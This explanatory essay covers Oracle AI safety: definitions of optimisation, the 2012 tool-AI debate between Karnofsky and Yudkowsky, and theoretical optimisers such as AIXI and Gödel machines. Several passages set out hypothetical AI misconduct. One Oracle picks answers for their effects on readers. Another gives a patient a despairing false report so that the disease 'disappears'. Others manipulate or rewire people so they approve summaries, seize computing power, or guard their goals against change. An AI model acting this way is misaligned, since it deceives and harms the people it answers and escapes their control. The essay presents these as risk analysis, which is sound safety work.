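# Whether learning systems that do not modify themselves optimise, and what follows for the safety of Oracle AI

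## What do "Oracle", "self-modifying" and "optimisation" mean?

An Oracle AI is an artificial intelligence system built only to answer questions. It has no robot body, bank account or permission to send e-mail, and its builders intend it to affect the world only through its answers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested the name, according to *Oracle AI*, an encyclopaedia page on LessWrong, a forum that has hosted much of the debate. The idea comes from AI safety research, where people have long worried that a system far more capable than humans could steer the future by goals that its builders got wrong. Confining such a system to answering questions is meant as a precaution. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examined ways of controlling an Oracle and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous.

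Some supporters of Oracle AI go further and argue that an Oracle does not need the elaborate analysis of goals and incentives that an autonomous agent needs, especially if it never rewrites its own code. Their opponents reply that a program can stay as its programmers wrote it and still search through options, make plans, write other programs and choose its answers by some criterion, so most of the analysis still applies. A fair amount of the disagreement arises because both sides use words that have several meanings.

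### Oracle, tool and agent

Google Maps compares possible routes, scores each on things like distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the result can change a setting or ignore the screen. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, used this example in a 2012 critique of an AI safety group, in a passage that circulates as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*. He called this kind of software a tool and distinguished it from an agent. Both first calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given the data D. A tool then summarises the calculation for the user, whereas an agent carries out A. If engineers connected the route planner to a car's steering, they would have an agent with the same route-finding code.

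Karnofsky also distinguished the tool from the Oracle. In the discussions he had seen, an Oracle was either a hostile agent in a locked box or an agent with a utility function (a numerical score over outcomes, which the agent tries to maximise) so well designed that the agent would want to answer helpfully. The tool had no utility function.

The words "Oracle", "tool" and "agent" are less confusing if each describes a different thing. "Oracle" describes a system's channel to the world, which consists of answers. "Tool" describes a division of labour in which the software computes and displays plans or information, and the user takes every action. "Agent" describes how a system selects its outputs, which is for the consequences it expects them to have. The labels can then overlap. Suppose a company trains its route planner to forecast arrival times accurately, and the planner comes to display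 whichever route will send ten thousand drivers where they will make its forecast accurate. The planner is an Oracle because it still only displays routes, and it is also an agent because it selects those routes for their effects.

The LessWrong page instead reserves "True Oracular AI" for goal-directed systems whose goals concern answering questions, and calls the rest "Oracular non-AIs". These include advisors, which work out what people ought to do; question-answerers, which combine data with a question; and predictors, which turn a body of data into a probability distribution over future data. The "non-AI" label is based on the premise that anything deserving the name AI has goals. This premise is a poor way to settle the disputed question of whether a very capable question-answerer has to have goals.

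### What can change in a system that learns

Most current AI systems are neural networks, and a language model is a neural network that continues text. Its source code is a fairly short program that fixes the order in which the computer multiplies and adds numbers. Nearly everything the network has learned is held in its weights, which are numbers set during training, often many billions of them. In a forward pass, the program turns the input text into numbers, runs these once through the layers of weights, and produces a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the next pass. Before the model is used, a separate program trains it by gradient descent. This program repeatedly runs the network on examples, measures its error, calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the error, and makes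 those changes. When training ends, the developer saves the weights and runs copies of them for users.

Four things can change in such a system:

- **Source code:** the program that runs the network.
- **Weights:** the numbers that training adjusts.
- **Working state:** the intermediate results of a forward pass (activations), the text so far, including the model's own earlier output (the context), and any notes that the system stores and reads again later.
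- **Other programs:** new software that the system writes, which may run on other machines and may itself be a learning system.

Read narrowly, "non-self-modifying" excludes only changes to source code. Karnofsky had this reading in mind when he described the common picture of an AI rewriting its own source code. A neural network qualifies on this reading even during training, while all its weights are changing, because its code stays the same. A stricter reading also excludes changes to the weights, and a language model with fixed weights meets it while answering a user. Neither reading excludes changes to working state or the writing of other programs. A model with fixed weights can read a manual in its context, write down a method, follow it an hour later and produce a program to do the rest of the job.

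In the safety debate, self-modification usually means that a system deliberately changes its own code or parameters. In ordinary training, an outside program adjusts the weights, so the network learns without modifying itself in that sense.

Some participants in the debate reject the distinction. They argue that an Oracle must learn new things to answer hard questions, that learning is a form of self-modification, and that learning well requires a model of oneself, including what one knows, where the gaps are and how to fill them. They doubt that anyone could train a system to reason this way without it also working out that more computing power would help. Their point about self-models deserves an answer whether or not learning counts as self-modification. But if every change of internal state counts, a pocket calculator modifies itself whenever someone presses a key, and the term no longer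 distinguishes one system from another. Anyone who offers "no self-modification" as a safety property therefore has to say which of the four things stays fixed.

In late 2026, leading language models mostly keep their weights fixed during use. On 27 October 2026, Google Research's *The sleep framework* described deployed models as "largely static", with knowledge that ends at a fixed date. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs*, a 2026 paper from the machine learning conference ICML, describes them similarly. If a user tells a model that it did well, its weights don't change. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* gives a reason to prefer this: hostile users could easily teach a model that updated on every conversation to be racist, and even well-meaning users would probably make it forget its original training. Developers who want a deployed system to improve with use can store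 what it learns outside the weights. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* lists stored memory and an agent's revisions of its own instructions alongside changes to the weights.

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, described one exception in *real time rl for composer* (March 2026). The company collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with its Composer model, turns them into reward signals, computes how to adjust all the weights, and can release a new checkpoint (a saved set of weights) every five hours. Composer's weights therefore change with use, but Cursor's training system changes them, and the checkpoint stays the same between releases.

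The difference between notes and weights matters in practice. An operator can delete a harmful document that a model retrieves, but nobody knows how to reliably remove harmful patterns from the weights, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out in *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*. Google Research's article proposes giving models a "sleep" phase in which they absorb new facts. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that learning in the weights may be closer than most people assume, with serious implications for safety research that takes frozen weights for granted. Most companies currently run their models with fixed weights, but an argument for Oracle safety that relies on this needs somebody to keep them fixed.

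### Three definitions of optimisation

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of optimisation. *Defining optimization*, from the agent theory group Dovetail, lists finding an exact definition among the group's core research problems. Three proposals come up often, and they classify some quite simple machines differently.

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call a system an optimiser if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function that the system itself explicitly represents. Their example of a non-optimiser is a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle but runs no search. The cap is a product of optimisation, because a human designer searched through possible stoppers to find it. They say much the same of image classifiers.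 Gradient descent, which they call the base optimiser, selects the weights for low error, but the finished network does not, in general, optimise anything. If training produces a network that runs its own search, they call that network a mesa-optimiser.

On this view, behaviour cannot settle whether a system optimises, because one can describe anything as maximising something. The bottle cap, for example, maximises a score that is 1 if it does what it in fact does and 0 otherwise. Hubinger and colleagues ultimately worry about a system that pushes towards a coherent and unsafe objective. They assume that internal search is enough structure to expect coherent objectives, but concede that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for them.

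Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, leaves the inside alone and measures the result. Take all the possible outcomes, rank them by preference, and count those at least as good as the one that came about. If there are N outcomes in total and n of them are at least that good, then

optimisation power = log₂(N / n) bits.

A system that achieves the best of 1,024 outcomes has exerted log₂(1,024) = 10 bits of optimisation power. One that achieves the 16th best has exerted log₂(1,024/16) = 6 bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives the example of achieving the second-best of eight outcomes. Two outcomes are at least that good, so the power is log₂(8/2) = 2 bits. Each additional bit halves the number of outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved. If the outcomes are not equally likely to begin with, the measure uses probabilities instead of counts.

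The weakness of this measure is that somebody has to supply the ranking. An observer can put whatever path a system happened to follow at the top and call the system a powerful optimiser, a problem raised in the discussion of *Introduction to Optimization*. Yudkowsky's safeguard is to allow talk of goals only if stating the goal, and how strongly the system pursues it, shortens the whole description of what happens. A coin that lands heads thirty times in a row scores 30 bits for a preference for heads, but "it always lands heads" already describes what happens without mentioning a goal. A commenter on the essay also pointed out that if any optimiser one might meet would exert at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence against an optimiser, even though chance would do as well only once in 1,024 tries.

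*The ground of optimization* (Alex Flint, 2020) defines an optimising system by how a whole physical system behaves over time. Such a system tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, its basin of attraction, and continues to do so if disturbed on the way. Flint's first example is a program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent on (x² − 2)². The slope of this function is 4x(x² − 2). Starting from x = 1, the slope is −4, so with a step size of 0.001 the next estimate is 1.004, and the estimates gradually rise towards 1.41421. If someone overwrites the current estimate with 3 mid-run, the program gradually returns to the same answer. Very little software can recover from that kind of interference. An estimate of −1 is outside the basin, so if someone overwrites the estimate with that value, the program settles on minus the square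 root of two.

By this standard, a ball in a valley is a weak optimising system and a growing tree is a robust one, although neither represents an objective. The bottle cap fails again, this time because the water merely stays where it was and a molecule that gets out shows no tendency to return. A network that recognises faces in a single forward pass also fails. One objection is that the definition requires a period during which the system can be disturbed. A program that minimised a function by solving an equation in one step would seem to be optimising, yet it has no gradually improving estimate to disturb.

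The table applies the three definitions to a thermostat, a chess program, and a lookup table that lists the program's move for every position. This lookup table would be far too large to build.

| | Internal search (Hubinger and colleagues) | Bits (Yudkowsky) | Return to a target (Flint) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | A few, but talk of goals adds nothing | Yes, with heater and room |
| Lookup table | No | As many as the chess program | Only with the board and the game |
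| Chess program | Yes | Many | Yes, with the board and the game |

The thermostat contains a target temperature, which is a kind of criterion, but it has no range of options to search. It switches the heater on below the target and off above it. If an unregulated room could equally well end up in any of 32 one-degree bands, and the thermostat holds it in one, the result measures 5 bits. The thermostat fails the economy test, because describing its switch predicts the room's temperature just as well as describing its goal. It clearly meets Flint's definition, because if someone opens a window for a minute and the room cools, the temperature climbs back.

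The chess program generates the legal moves, looks ahead through the replies, scores the resulting positions with an evaluation function that its programmers wrote, and plays the move with the best score. If a position allows 32 moves and the program finds the best one, that is 5 bits of optimisation, and forty such choices make 200 bits. The program's source code does not change during the game.

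The lookup table plays the same moves as the program, so measuring results cannot distinguish them, but by Hubinger and colleagues' definition the table, like the bottle cap, is not an optimiser. Two commenters on Yudkowsky's essay had a similar argument about checkers. One suggested that because a program could now play provably correct checkers, the game required no optimisation power, just as water needs none to run downhill. The other replied that producing a solution still takes optimisation, whether or not somebody already has it. The search that produced the table happened earlier, in another machine. On Flint's definition, the answer depends on where one draws the system's boundary. The table alone does not tend towards any particular state, and a corrupted entry stays corrupted. If the table is connected to a board and a weaker opponent's moves count as disturbances, the position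 tends towards a win whatever the opponent tries. Similarly, a network producing a single answer may be no more of an optimising system than the face recogniser is, but the Oracle and the people who keep acting on its advice could together form a robust one.

### Hypotheses, answers and states of the world

Systems can search over very different kinds of thing, and for Oracles this difference matters at least as much as the choice of definition. The route planner illustrates three kinds. Its developers may search over hypotheses to find the model of traffic that best fits last month's data. The planner searches over answers when it looks for the route with the shortest predicted time. It would search over states of the world if it compared what would happen on the roads after each possible display and chose the display based on the result.

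Arguments that every Oracle must be an agent tend to conflate these. In *Dreams of Friendliness*, an essay that Karnofsky quotes, Yudkowsky held that even a machine that only answers questions must be a powerful optimisation process. He argued that it must plan how to acquire knowledge, distil sensory data, select answers from the possible responses, and improve its own source code. Distilling data is a search over hypotheses, and selecting answers is a search over responses. Planning how to acquire knowledge may well involve acting on the world, if the plan includes experiments or purchases. Improving the source code is self-modification, which a designer might leave out. All four hit narrow targets in a large space, so they all score highly in bits, and we can't tell from that score which of them a given Oracle performs.

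The LessWrong page extends the argument to conclude that an Oracle might turn all the matter around it into computers. The reasoning is that a system with correct beliefs must have selected them from many incorrect ones, that this selection is optimisation with correct beliefs as its goal, and that more computing power would serve that goal. But selecting beliefs does not imply having a goal that extends to actions. A search over hypotheses can only select a hypothesis, and converting the planet into hardware is an action. An Oracle would choose that action only if it also searched over actions and scored them by how much they would improve its beliefs. A very capable Oracle might do this, but showing that it would requires a further argument.

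Karnofsky's tool falls between the cases. When it computes the best action for a user, it compares states of the world inside its model, such as a future in which the driver takes the motorway and one in which the driver takes the coast road. If its programmers built it as Karnofsky described, it does not also compare futures in which the driver sees different screens. Both comparisons could use the same model of roads and drivers, but only the second includes the system's own output among the actions being evaluated.

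## What did the 2012 dispute over "tool AI" claim?

The dispute began after people kept asking GiveWell to evaluate the Singularity Institute, a small charity that wanted to work out how to make an AI far more capable than humans pursue goals that humans could live with. The institute called such an AI "Friendly". Karnofsky, of GiveWell, suspected that nobody would need a theory of Friendliness, because developers could build a system that worked out good plans and left people to carry them out. He discussed the idea with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported the institute, in a phone call and six weeks of e-mails, which they published as *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). In May 2012 he made it one of three main objections to the institute's work in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. Yudkowsky, who worked at the institute, replied the following month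 in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (Yudkowsky, 2012).

### Karnofsky's program

Tallinn thought that a very powerful AI would probably arise by improving its own code. Karnofsky replied that computers had overtaken humans at arithmetic almost overnight without improving their own code. They followed procedures that people already understood, only faster and more reliably. If researchers came to understand how humans turn data into predictions, he argued, they could program that procedure too, and the computer would only have to report its predictions.

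He then wrote the idea out as pseudocode. In simplified form, it runs:

```
score = a scoring rule built from the user's request
for each action on the list of possible actions:
    outcome = predict(action, data)
    if score(outcome) is the highest so far:
        best = action
report(best)
```

Suppose a user asks for the fastest way to the airport. The first line turns this request into a scoring rule, such as minus the minutes until arrival. Karnofsky wanted this step to interpret requests about as well as a person would. The loop then takes the first action on the list, driving by the motorway, and `predict` estimates that the user would arrive in 40 minutes if they did that. The motorway scores −40, and the program keeps it. The coast road takes 55 minutes and scores −55, so the program drops it. The train takes 35 minutes, scores −35 and replaces the motorway. At the end of the list,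 `report` displays the train journey, breaks it into stages, and shows what the program predicts for different times and under different assumptions. The data and the list of actions stay fixed throughout. Karnofsky thought that only `predict` would have to do something that people and computers of the time could not.

No line of this program carries out the chosen action or changes the program. The loop compares journeys, not reports. In his 2012 essay, Karnofsky accepted that a tool might misunderstand a question, but he saw no reason to expect it to deceive anyone. He considered it a category error to say that such a program wants something. He believed that almost all existing software could run this way. For example, Watson, IBM's quiz-playing system, gave its answers aloud on television, but it could just as easily display its top candidates with their scores.

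Karnofsky also answered people who expected a tool to turn into an agent sooner or later. He argued that if the program needs more data, it can explain what it would collect and why, and someone else can do the collecting. Developers who want it to improve itself can run the process for a set number of rounds and end up with a better tool. He doubted that a team in a race for power would slow down to apply a theory of Friendliness if it was already ignoring conventional wisdom about safety by connecting its program directly to the world.

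Tallinn said he was "definitely concerned" about the prediction function, `predict`. He asked what the program would do with an extremely hard mathematical question, and what would stop it from grabbing more computing power to answer it. In his view, Karnofsky was hiding every problem inside `predict`. Karnofsky replied that people routinely imagine the consequences of an action without performing it, and that a program modelled on human prediction could do the same. This is a good answer if `predict` is a fixed formula running on fixed hardware, but a weaker one if good predictions require the program to choose experiments or acquire resources. The pseudocode does not specify which kind of function `predict` would be.

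Tallinn also worried about what people might attach to the predictor. Someone could write a short "master" program that queries the predictor for data packets to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere, sends them, and repeats the process. The combination would be an agent, even though the predictor itself had not changed. Karnofsky agreed that this would probably be easy, but he was more worried about a person using the tool to take over the world.

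### The four missing parts

Yudkowsky called Karnofsky's proposal a "non-self-modifying planning Oracle". In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, he called four of its parts "magical": the grasp of the user's aims, the model of the world, the planner, and the explanation to the user. He meant only that nobody had yet said how these parts work.

The airport request makes the user's aims look easy to specify, because minutes are easy to count. Stuart Armstrong's *Tools versus agents* (2012) considers a superintelligent tool that someone asks to prevent human suffering. A plan to kill everyone would score perfectly. An agent would carry out that plan, whereas a tool would show it to its users, who could reject it and rephrase the request. Armstrong accepted this as a real advantage. But he expected the tool's list of plans to be very long, with endless variations on killing or lobotomising everybody,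 and thought the plans people would want might not appear on it at all.

Karnofsky hoped to build the world model by copying the human method of prediction and running it on better hardware. Yudkowsky doubted that humans had one simple method to copy. People often get their best results by studying a problem and inventing a new procedure for it, as they did when they wrote programs to solve the Rubik's Cube.

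The planner cannot work as written, because the loop tries every possible action. A plan made of 20 successive choices with 10 options each has 10²⁰ versions, and a computer that checked a billion of them per second would need more than 3,000 years. Yudkowsky pointed out that even Google Maps doesn't check every route, and that he would build a route planner with a standard method called A* search. This method explores junctions in order of a priority number, lowest first:

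priority = minutes driven so far + w × estimated minutes remaining.

In plain A*, the weight w is 1, and if the estimates are never too high, the search finds the fastest route. A programmer who needs a quicker search can raise w, which makes the program favour junctions that seem close to the destination. The route it finds may then take up to w times as long as the fastest one.

Suppose a driver can cross a river by a bridge or a tunnel. The bridge is 10 minutes away, with an estimated 28 minutes of driving after it. The tunnel is 30 minutes away, with an estimated 14 minutes after it. The true remaining times are 30 and 15 minutes, so the bridge route takes 40 minutes and the tunnel route takes 45. With w = 1, the priorities are 38 for the bridge and 44 for the tunnel, so the program explores the bridge first and returns the 40-minute route. With w = 2, the priorities are 66 and 58, so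 the program explores the tunnel first, finds the 45-minute route and stops, because 45 is lower than 66.

The map, the estimates and the user's aim are the same in both runs, yet the answers differ. Yudkowsky expected this effect to be much larger in a general planner, whose answers would depend partly on which plans its search method could easily generate. Losing five minutes on the way to the airport is harmless, and this example doesn't show that a general planner's shortcuts would be dangerous. But because the answer also depends on the search method, someone who had thoroughly checked the scoring rule still wouldn't know what kind of plan to expect.

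### Explaining a plan to the user

The fourth part, `report`, caused the most trouble. If someone asks Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, why they should move a pawn, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If an Oracle recommends a DNA sequence whose protein will cure cancer, people cannot check that the protein will fold as predicted. Yudkowsky imagined that users who had to take a dozen answers on faith would demand understandable plans, and the builders would then have to define "understandable".

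His own attempt had the program model the user and the universe, predict how closely the user's beliefs would match reality after each possible explanation, and choose an explanation on that basis. Karnofsky's loop compares actions the user might take, whereas this program would compare things it might tell the user.

Yudkowsky illustrated the danger with an example from a LessWrong commenter, Viliam_Bur, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. A drug might cost $20,000 and work nine times out of ten, while an operation might cost $50,000 and nearly always work. If Karnofsky's original program scored actions only by their cost and whether the disease was gone, it would report the patient's death as the best action, since death removes the disease for free. The display would expose the flaw in the scoring rule before it did any harm. The patient would then add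 the condition that they must survive, and the next run would recommend the drug or the operation.

Now suppose that the program chooses among possible answers and scores them by whether they leave the patient with accurate beliefs and get rid of the disease cheaply. One possible answer states that there is no cure, that the patient will soon die, and that this report is 99.999% reliable. The program predicts that a patient who reads this will despair and end their life. The report would then be accurate, even if it was false before the program displayed it, and the disease would be gone at no cost, so this answer gets the top score. The patient's reading of the answer was the safeguard in the original version, but this plan depends on it.

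Other criteria fail in other ways. A program scored on good outcomes rather than accuracy might tell the patient something false that leads to an outcome it counts as good. One scored on the patient's happiness might persuade them to take drugs. Yudkowsky wanted to show that "just make suggestions" is an English phrase that somebody still has to turn into a program. He did not claim that any particular failure was certain.

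The disease example requires a program that compares possible answers, predicts how the reader would react to each, and counts the results in the score. Karnofsky's pseudocode does none of this, and in the comments below Yudkowsky's reply, Karnofsky explained how he would keep it that way. A fixed procedure with no utility function would print the plan, and another would answer questions about its effects. Yudkowsky doubted that fixed procedures could explain very much. Every plan has a huge number of effects, and a printer that listed them all would never finish. For example, a plan might free up computer storage by overwriting everybody's music collection. To pick out this effect as worth mentioning, the printer would need information about how people value their music. Yudkowsky said it was "not unthinkable" that someone could build a superhuman planner whose thoughts people could read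 without the program reasoning about its audience in this way, but he thought it would be hard at the least.

Armstrong similarly concluded that the criterion for a good summary takes the place of the agent's utility function. If the criterion is that people in the future would agree that the summary was good, rewiring their minds until they agree could satisfy it. The builders could not pick out the better summaries by eye, because they wouldn't know what plans the summaries described. They could train the program on toy problems and do spot checks, but Armstrong considered this weak protection and judged a tool only slightly safer than an agent.

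His argument is strong against a tool that adapts its summaries to the reader. It is weaker against Karnofsky's fixed printer, which cannot manipulate anyone this way but may omit important effects. Neither side showed how capable a planner could become before a fixed printer stopped being good enough.

### The argument from ordinary software

Karnofsky agreed that these problems were not trivial but thought programmers solved them all the time. In the comments on *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, he wrote that a printout of Google Maps' internal calculations would mean nothing to him, but he can see from the route on the screen where he will go and roughly how long it will take. Developers usually build a program, look at its results through an interface, fix whatever seems wrong and try again. They rarely prove that it is safe before first running it.

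He proposed to develop a powerful planner in the same way. Its developers would have it print a plan, question it about the plan's effects, and adjust it until its plans looked safe and desirable. They would carry out those plans by other means, and automate more of the process only after the program had a good record. He asked why a method that had worked for other software should stop working for a very capable AI.

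Yudkowsky first argued that people overestimate how much software works by making suggestions, because they notice the software that interacts with them. Computers reallocate memory and cars change their fuel mixture without anyone's approval, and factory robots and high-frequency trading programs also act without it.

He also denied that software is automatically understandable. The winning entry for the Netflix Prize, a million-dollar contest to predict which films people would like, combined 107 algorithms. He thought it would be considerably harder to find out why it recommended a film, or why a trained neural network classified something as it did, than why Google Maps chose a road. His own plans for a Friendly AI required programmers to understand parts of the system as it developed, and he guessed that this might be 30% of the total difficulty.

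More broadly, he objected to arguing by analogy. He called it "reference class tennis", in which each person picks a favourite comparison, such as ordinary software or the industrial revolution, and insists that AI will turn out the same way. He preferred to discuss how a specific design would behave.

Karnofsky was not persuaded. He suspected that the Netflix Prize programmers had good interfaces for seeing why their system made its recommendations, and he asked for real examples of software where building and testing had failed and developers had needed something closer to proof. Another commenter suggested cryptographic libraries and the Space Shuttle's navigation software.

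These examples show where Karnofsky's method stops working. It relies on bad results becoming visible before they do serious damage. A driver soon notices a bad route and can take a different one tomorrow. But a broken cipher's output can look as random as a sound one's, so testers may see nothing wrong until an attacker has read the messages. A navigation error in orbit may leave no chance to try again. Plans from a very capable AI could resemble any of these cases. A lab can test a new protein on cells before giving it to anybody, but nobody can run a comparable trial of a plan to reorganise a country's economy.

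### What each of them conceded

By the end of the e-mails, Tallinn accepted that a program like Karnofsky's was possible. He also agreed that research on Friendliness would probably not help much once someone had built one, though it might help others to build a Friendly AI first. But for Karnofsky's scenario to make the institute's work pointless, the first AI at or above human level would have to be a tool of this kind, have no side effects, and be impossible to use to create a different kind of AI. Tallinn put the chance of all this at less than 10%, and probably less than 1%.

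Karnofsky called a powerful tool AI "enormously dangerous", because it would help its user get whatever the user wanted, including superweapons. He thought it would be safe with a well-meaning user who let other people impose checks and balances. He conceded to Tallinn that the program might be able to improve its own code. In the 2012 essay, he said he was not highly confident that intelligence always involves separate steps for listing actions and scoring them. That separation is what lets a programmer replace "do it" with "display it". In his last comment to Yudkowsky, he found it plausible that a very capable AI would need a substantially different approach from normal software.

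Yudkowsky conceded that people might build a smarter-than-human Oracle that did not improve itself, although he thought this unlikely. Its builders would not have to solve the problems that self-modification creates, and would have less need for a colleague experienced in reflective mathematics, which deals with systems that reason about themselves. But he said this "eliminates only one dimension of the work", and he would still have wanted mostly the same team. His examples support this, since the program in the disease example never has to change its own code.

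He also left open whether a planning Oracle might turn out to be the best design. He rejected the charge that the institute had been negligent in not discussing it, since so many researchers had their own favourite solutions and hardly any had proposed this one. He admitted that he had made little progress in specifying what people gain when a human approves an AI's suggestion. This is an important gap in his argument, because Karnofsky's case for tools depends on human approval being very valuable.

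Karnofsky later moved some way towards his critics' position. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he recalled guessing that the difference between tools and agents might explain why so few AI experts shared the institute's concerns. After getting to know the field better, he came to think that the experts had no such argument. *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, a longer account in a personal Google document, adds two technical reasons. Deep learning, which trains large neural networks, seemed to make it extremely hard to see how a program reaches its answers. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding the results of its actions, seemed to make an effective agent easier and faster to build than an effective tool. He still saw some potential in tools, but thought the approach more likely to prove infeasible than he had before.

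## Can a program that never changes be a general optimiser?

Yudkowsky thought that giving up self-modification would spare an Oracle's builders only a small part of their work. Nobody in 2012 had a very capable Oracle to test this on, but theorists had already described several ideal learning systems in full mathematical detail, so we can identify the part of each that does the optimising. The best known, AIXI, uses a rule that never changes to pick the best of all possible plans. It combines a universal predictor with an instruction to choose the action with the highest expected reward.

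### Predicting with every program at once

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed a way to predict any sequence of data, such as the stream of bits from a camera. Imagine feeding a computer random coin flips as its program. A particular program of n bits comes up with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so short programs come up much more often than long ones. The universal prior of a string x is the probability that the computer's output begins with x. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, writes it as

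ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)),

where the sum runs over every program p whose output begins with x, and ℓ(p) is the program's length in bits. The probability that the next bit is 1 is then ξ(x1) / ξ(x). This procedure is called Solomonoff induction.

Suppose that there were only three programs:

| Output | Length | Weight | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000000… | 2 bits | 1/4 | 8/13 |
| 010101… | 3 bits | 1/8 | 4/13 |
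| 0101, then only ones | 5 bits | 1/32 | 1/13 |

The first bit is 0. All three programs predicted it, so their shares stay the same. The second bit is 1, which eliminates the program that prints only zeros. The other two have weights in the ratio 4 to 1, so the alternating program now has 80% of the total weight and the last program has 20%. Both correctly predict the third and fourth bits, which are 0 and 1. For the fifth bit, the predictor gives a probability of 80% to 0 and 20% to 1. If the bit is 0, only the alternating program is left.

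The predictor learned the pattern although its rule stayed the same. Only its record of the data grew. Solomonoff proved that with all programs included, this kind of learning works for any source of data whose probabilities a computer could calculate. Let μₜ be the true probability that bit t is 0, given the bits before it, and let ξₜ be the predicted one. Then, up to a constant,

expected total of (ξₜ − μₜ)² over all t ≤ ½ · ln 2 · K(μ),

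where K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that computes the true probabilities. If that program is 1,000 bits long, the squared errors add up to no more than about 347, however long the sequence continues. The errors must therefore shrink towards zero.

Solomonoff induction is a fixed rule that real computers can only approximate, because some programs calculate forever without printing another bit and no general method can identify all of them.

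### From predictor to agent

AIXI, which Hutter developed, uses the same weights for programs that describe an environment. Such a program takes the agent's actions as input and returns observations and rewards. In slightly simplified notation, AIXI's rule is

next action = arg max over y of [ max over p of Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) · V(p, q) ].

The sum runs over every environment program q that would have produced the observations so far, given the agent's past actions. V(p, q) is the total reward, from now until some horizon, if the agent follows policy p in environment q, where a policy fixes an action for every possible history. For each possible next action y, the rule finds the best policy that starts with y, and the agent takes the action whose best policy scores highest.

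AIXI has one press remaining on a machine with two buttons. Under a 2-bit environment program, the left button gives a reward of 1 and the right gives 0. Under a 3-bit program, the left gives 0 and the right gives 3. AIXI weights these programs by 1/4 and 1/8, so the left button scores 1/4 × 1 = 0.25 and the right scores 1/8 × 3 = 0.375, and AIXI presses the right button. A predictor with the same two programs would report that the first is twice as probable as the second, but would not press either button.

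AIXI adds only this comparison of actions to the predictor, and neither system rewrites itself. Maximisation alone doesn't quite distinguish them, because a predictor that has to name a single bit also picks the option with the lowest expected loss. The environment programs in AIXI's problem respond to the agent's choice, whereas the data in Hutter's prediction problem arrive in the same way whatever the predictor names. If an engineer used an Oracle's answers as the actions y in the equation and rewarded it for what happened afterwards, the Oracle would choose its answers for their effects, with no change to its code.

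Hutter proves that the universal predictor's average loss approaches that of a predictor given the true probabilities, but says that no comparable bound can hold for an agent. One bad early action can permanently rule out good outcomes, and the agent may have no way to know this beforehand.

AIXI needs the universal prior, so nobody can run it exactly either. Hutter also designed AIXItl, a version that a computer could run in principle. He shows that it is at least as good, in a sense he defines, as any other agent limited to programs of l bits and t steps per action. It needs about t · 2ˡ steps for each action, and for programs of only 100 bits, 2ˡ is more than 10³⁰. Computers can run cruder approximations. Hutter (2012) reports in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* that AIXI's approach can learn noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without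 being given the rules.

### Fixed programs that find programs

People who expect powerful AI to rewrite itself often think this would let it invent better methods than its programmers gave it. Yudkowsky argued that an Oracle that beat humans at solving the Rubik's Cube would have to do original computer science and write its own code. A fixed program can do this too, at least in theory.

The computer scientist Leonid Levin described such a program for problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as finding the factors of a large number. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, explains how it works. Levin search runs all possible programs side by side and gives each program p a fraction 2^(−ℓ(p)) of the computing time. Whenever a program produces an answer, the search checks it, and it stops at the first correct one. If some program p can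 solve the problem, the total time is at most

2^(ℓ(p)) × (the time p needs, plus the time to check its answer).

Suppose a 20-bit program can find and check the factors in one second. Levin search then needs at most 2²⁰ seconds, or about 12 days, even if nobody has ever thought of that program. If the program has 40 bits, the limit is about 35,000 years.

Hutter's own algorithm removes this multiplying factor. It searches through mathematical proofs for programs that provably solve the given problem within a stated time, and runs whichever has the lowest proven time limit so far. Roughly speaking, if there is a faster way to multiply large matrices, and a proof of its correctness and speed, the algorithm will eventually multiply matrices at a fifth of that speed or better. However, it has a fixed start-up time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. A proof of just 1,000 bits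 requires more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, so the result is of theoretical interest only.

The Gödel machine, introduced in *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003), does rewrite itself. It starts with an ordinary problem-solving program, a proof searcher, and axioms that describe its hardware, environment, utility function and initial code. The searcher generates proposed rewrites, each paired with a proof. When it finds a proof that making the rewrite now would yield more expected utility than leaving the code alone, the machine makes the rewrite. Leaving the code alone includes the option of continuing to search for something better, so the machine doesn't simply accept the first small improvement it finds.

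Schmidhuber's self-rewriting machine can replace any part of itself, including its proof searcher. Levin's and Hutter's programs find fast programs for the problem at hand, but they can't replace their own slow search methods. Schmidhuber argues that self-rewriting can remove the enormous slowdowns built into those methods, if the machine can prove that a faster method is useful. The machine has to ignore any change that it can't prove useful, and it must find the first proof with its original, slow searcher.

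In these models, self-rewriting adds speed. That could matter a great deal for safety, since a system that takes 12 days to solve a problem is much less dangerous than one that takes a second. But even the slow system searches for the best answer by a criterion, and somebody still has to get that criterion right.

### When would an agent choose to change itself?

Self-modification might also change what a system optimises for. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that a sufficiently intelligent system would protect its goals, because a future self with different goals would be less likely to achieve the present ones. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues modelled this argument mathematically and looked for exceptions.

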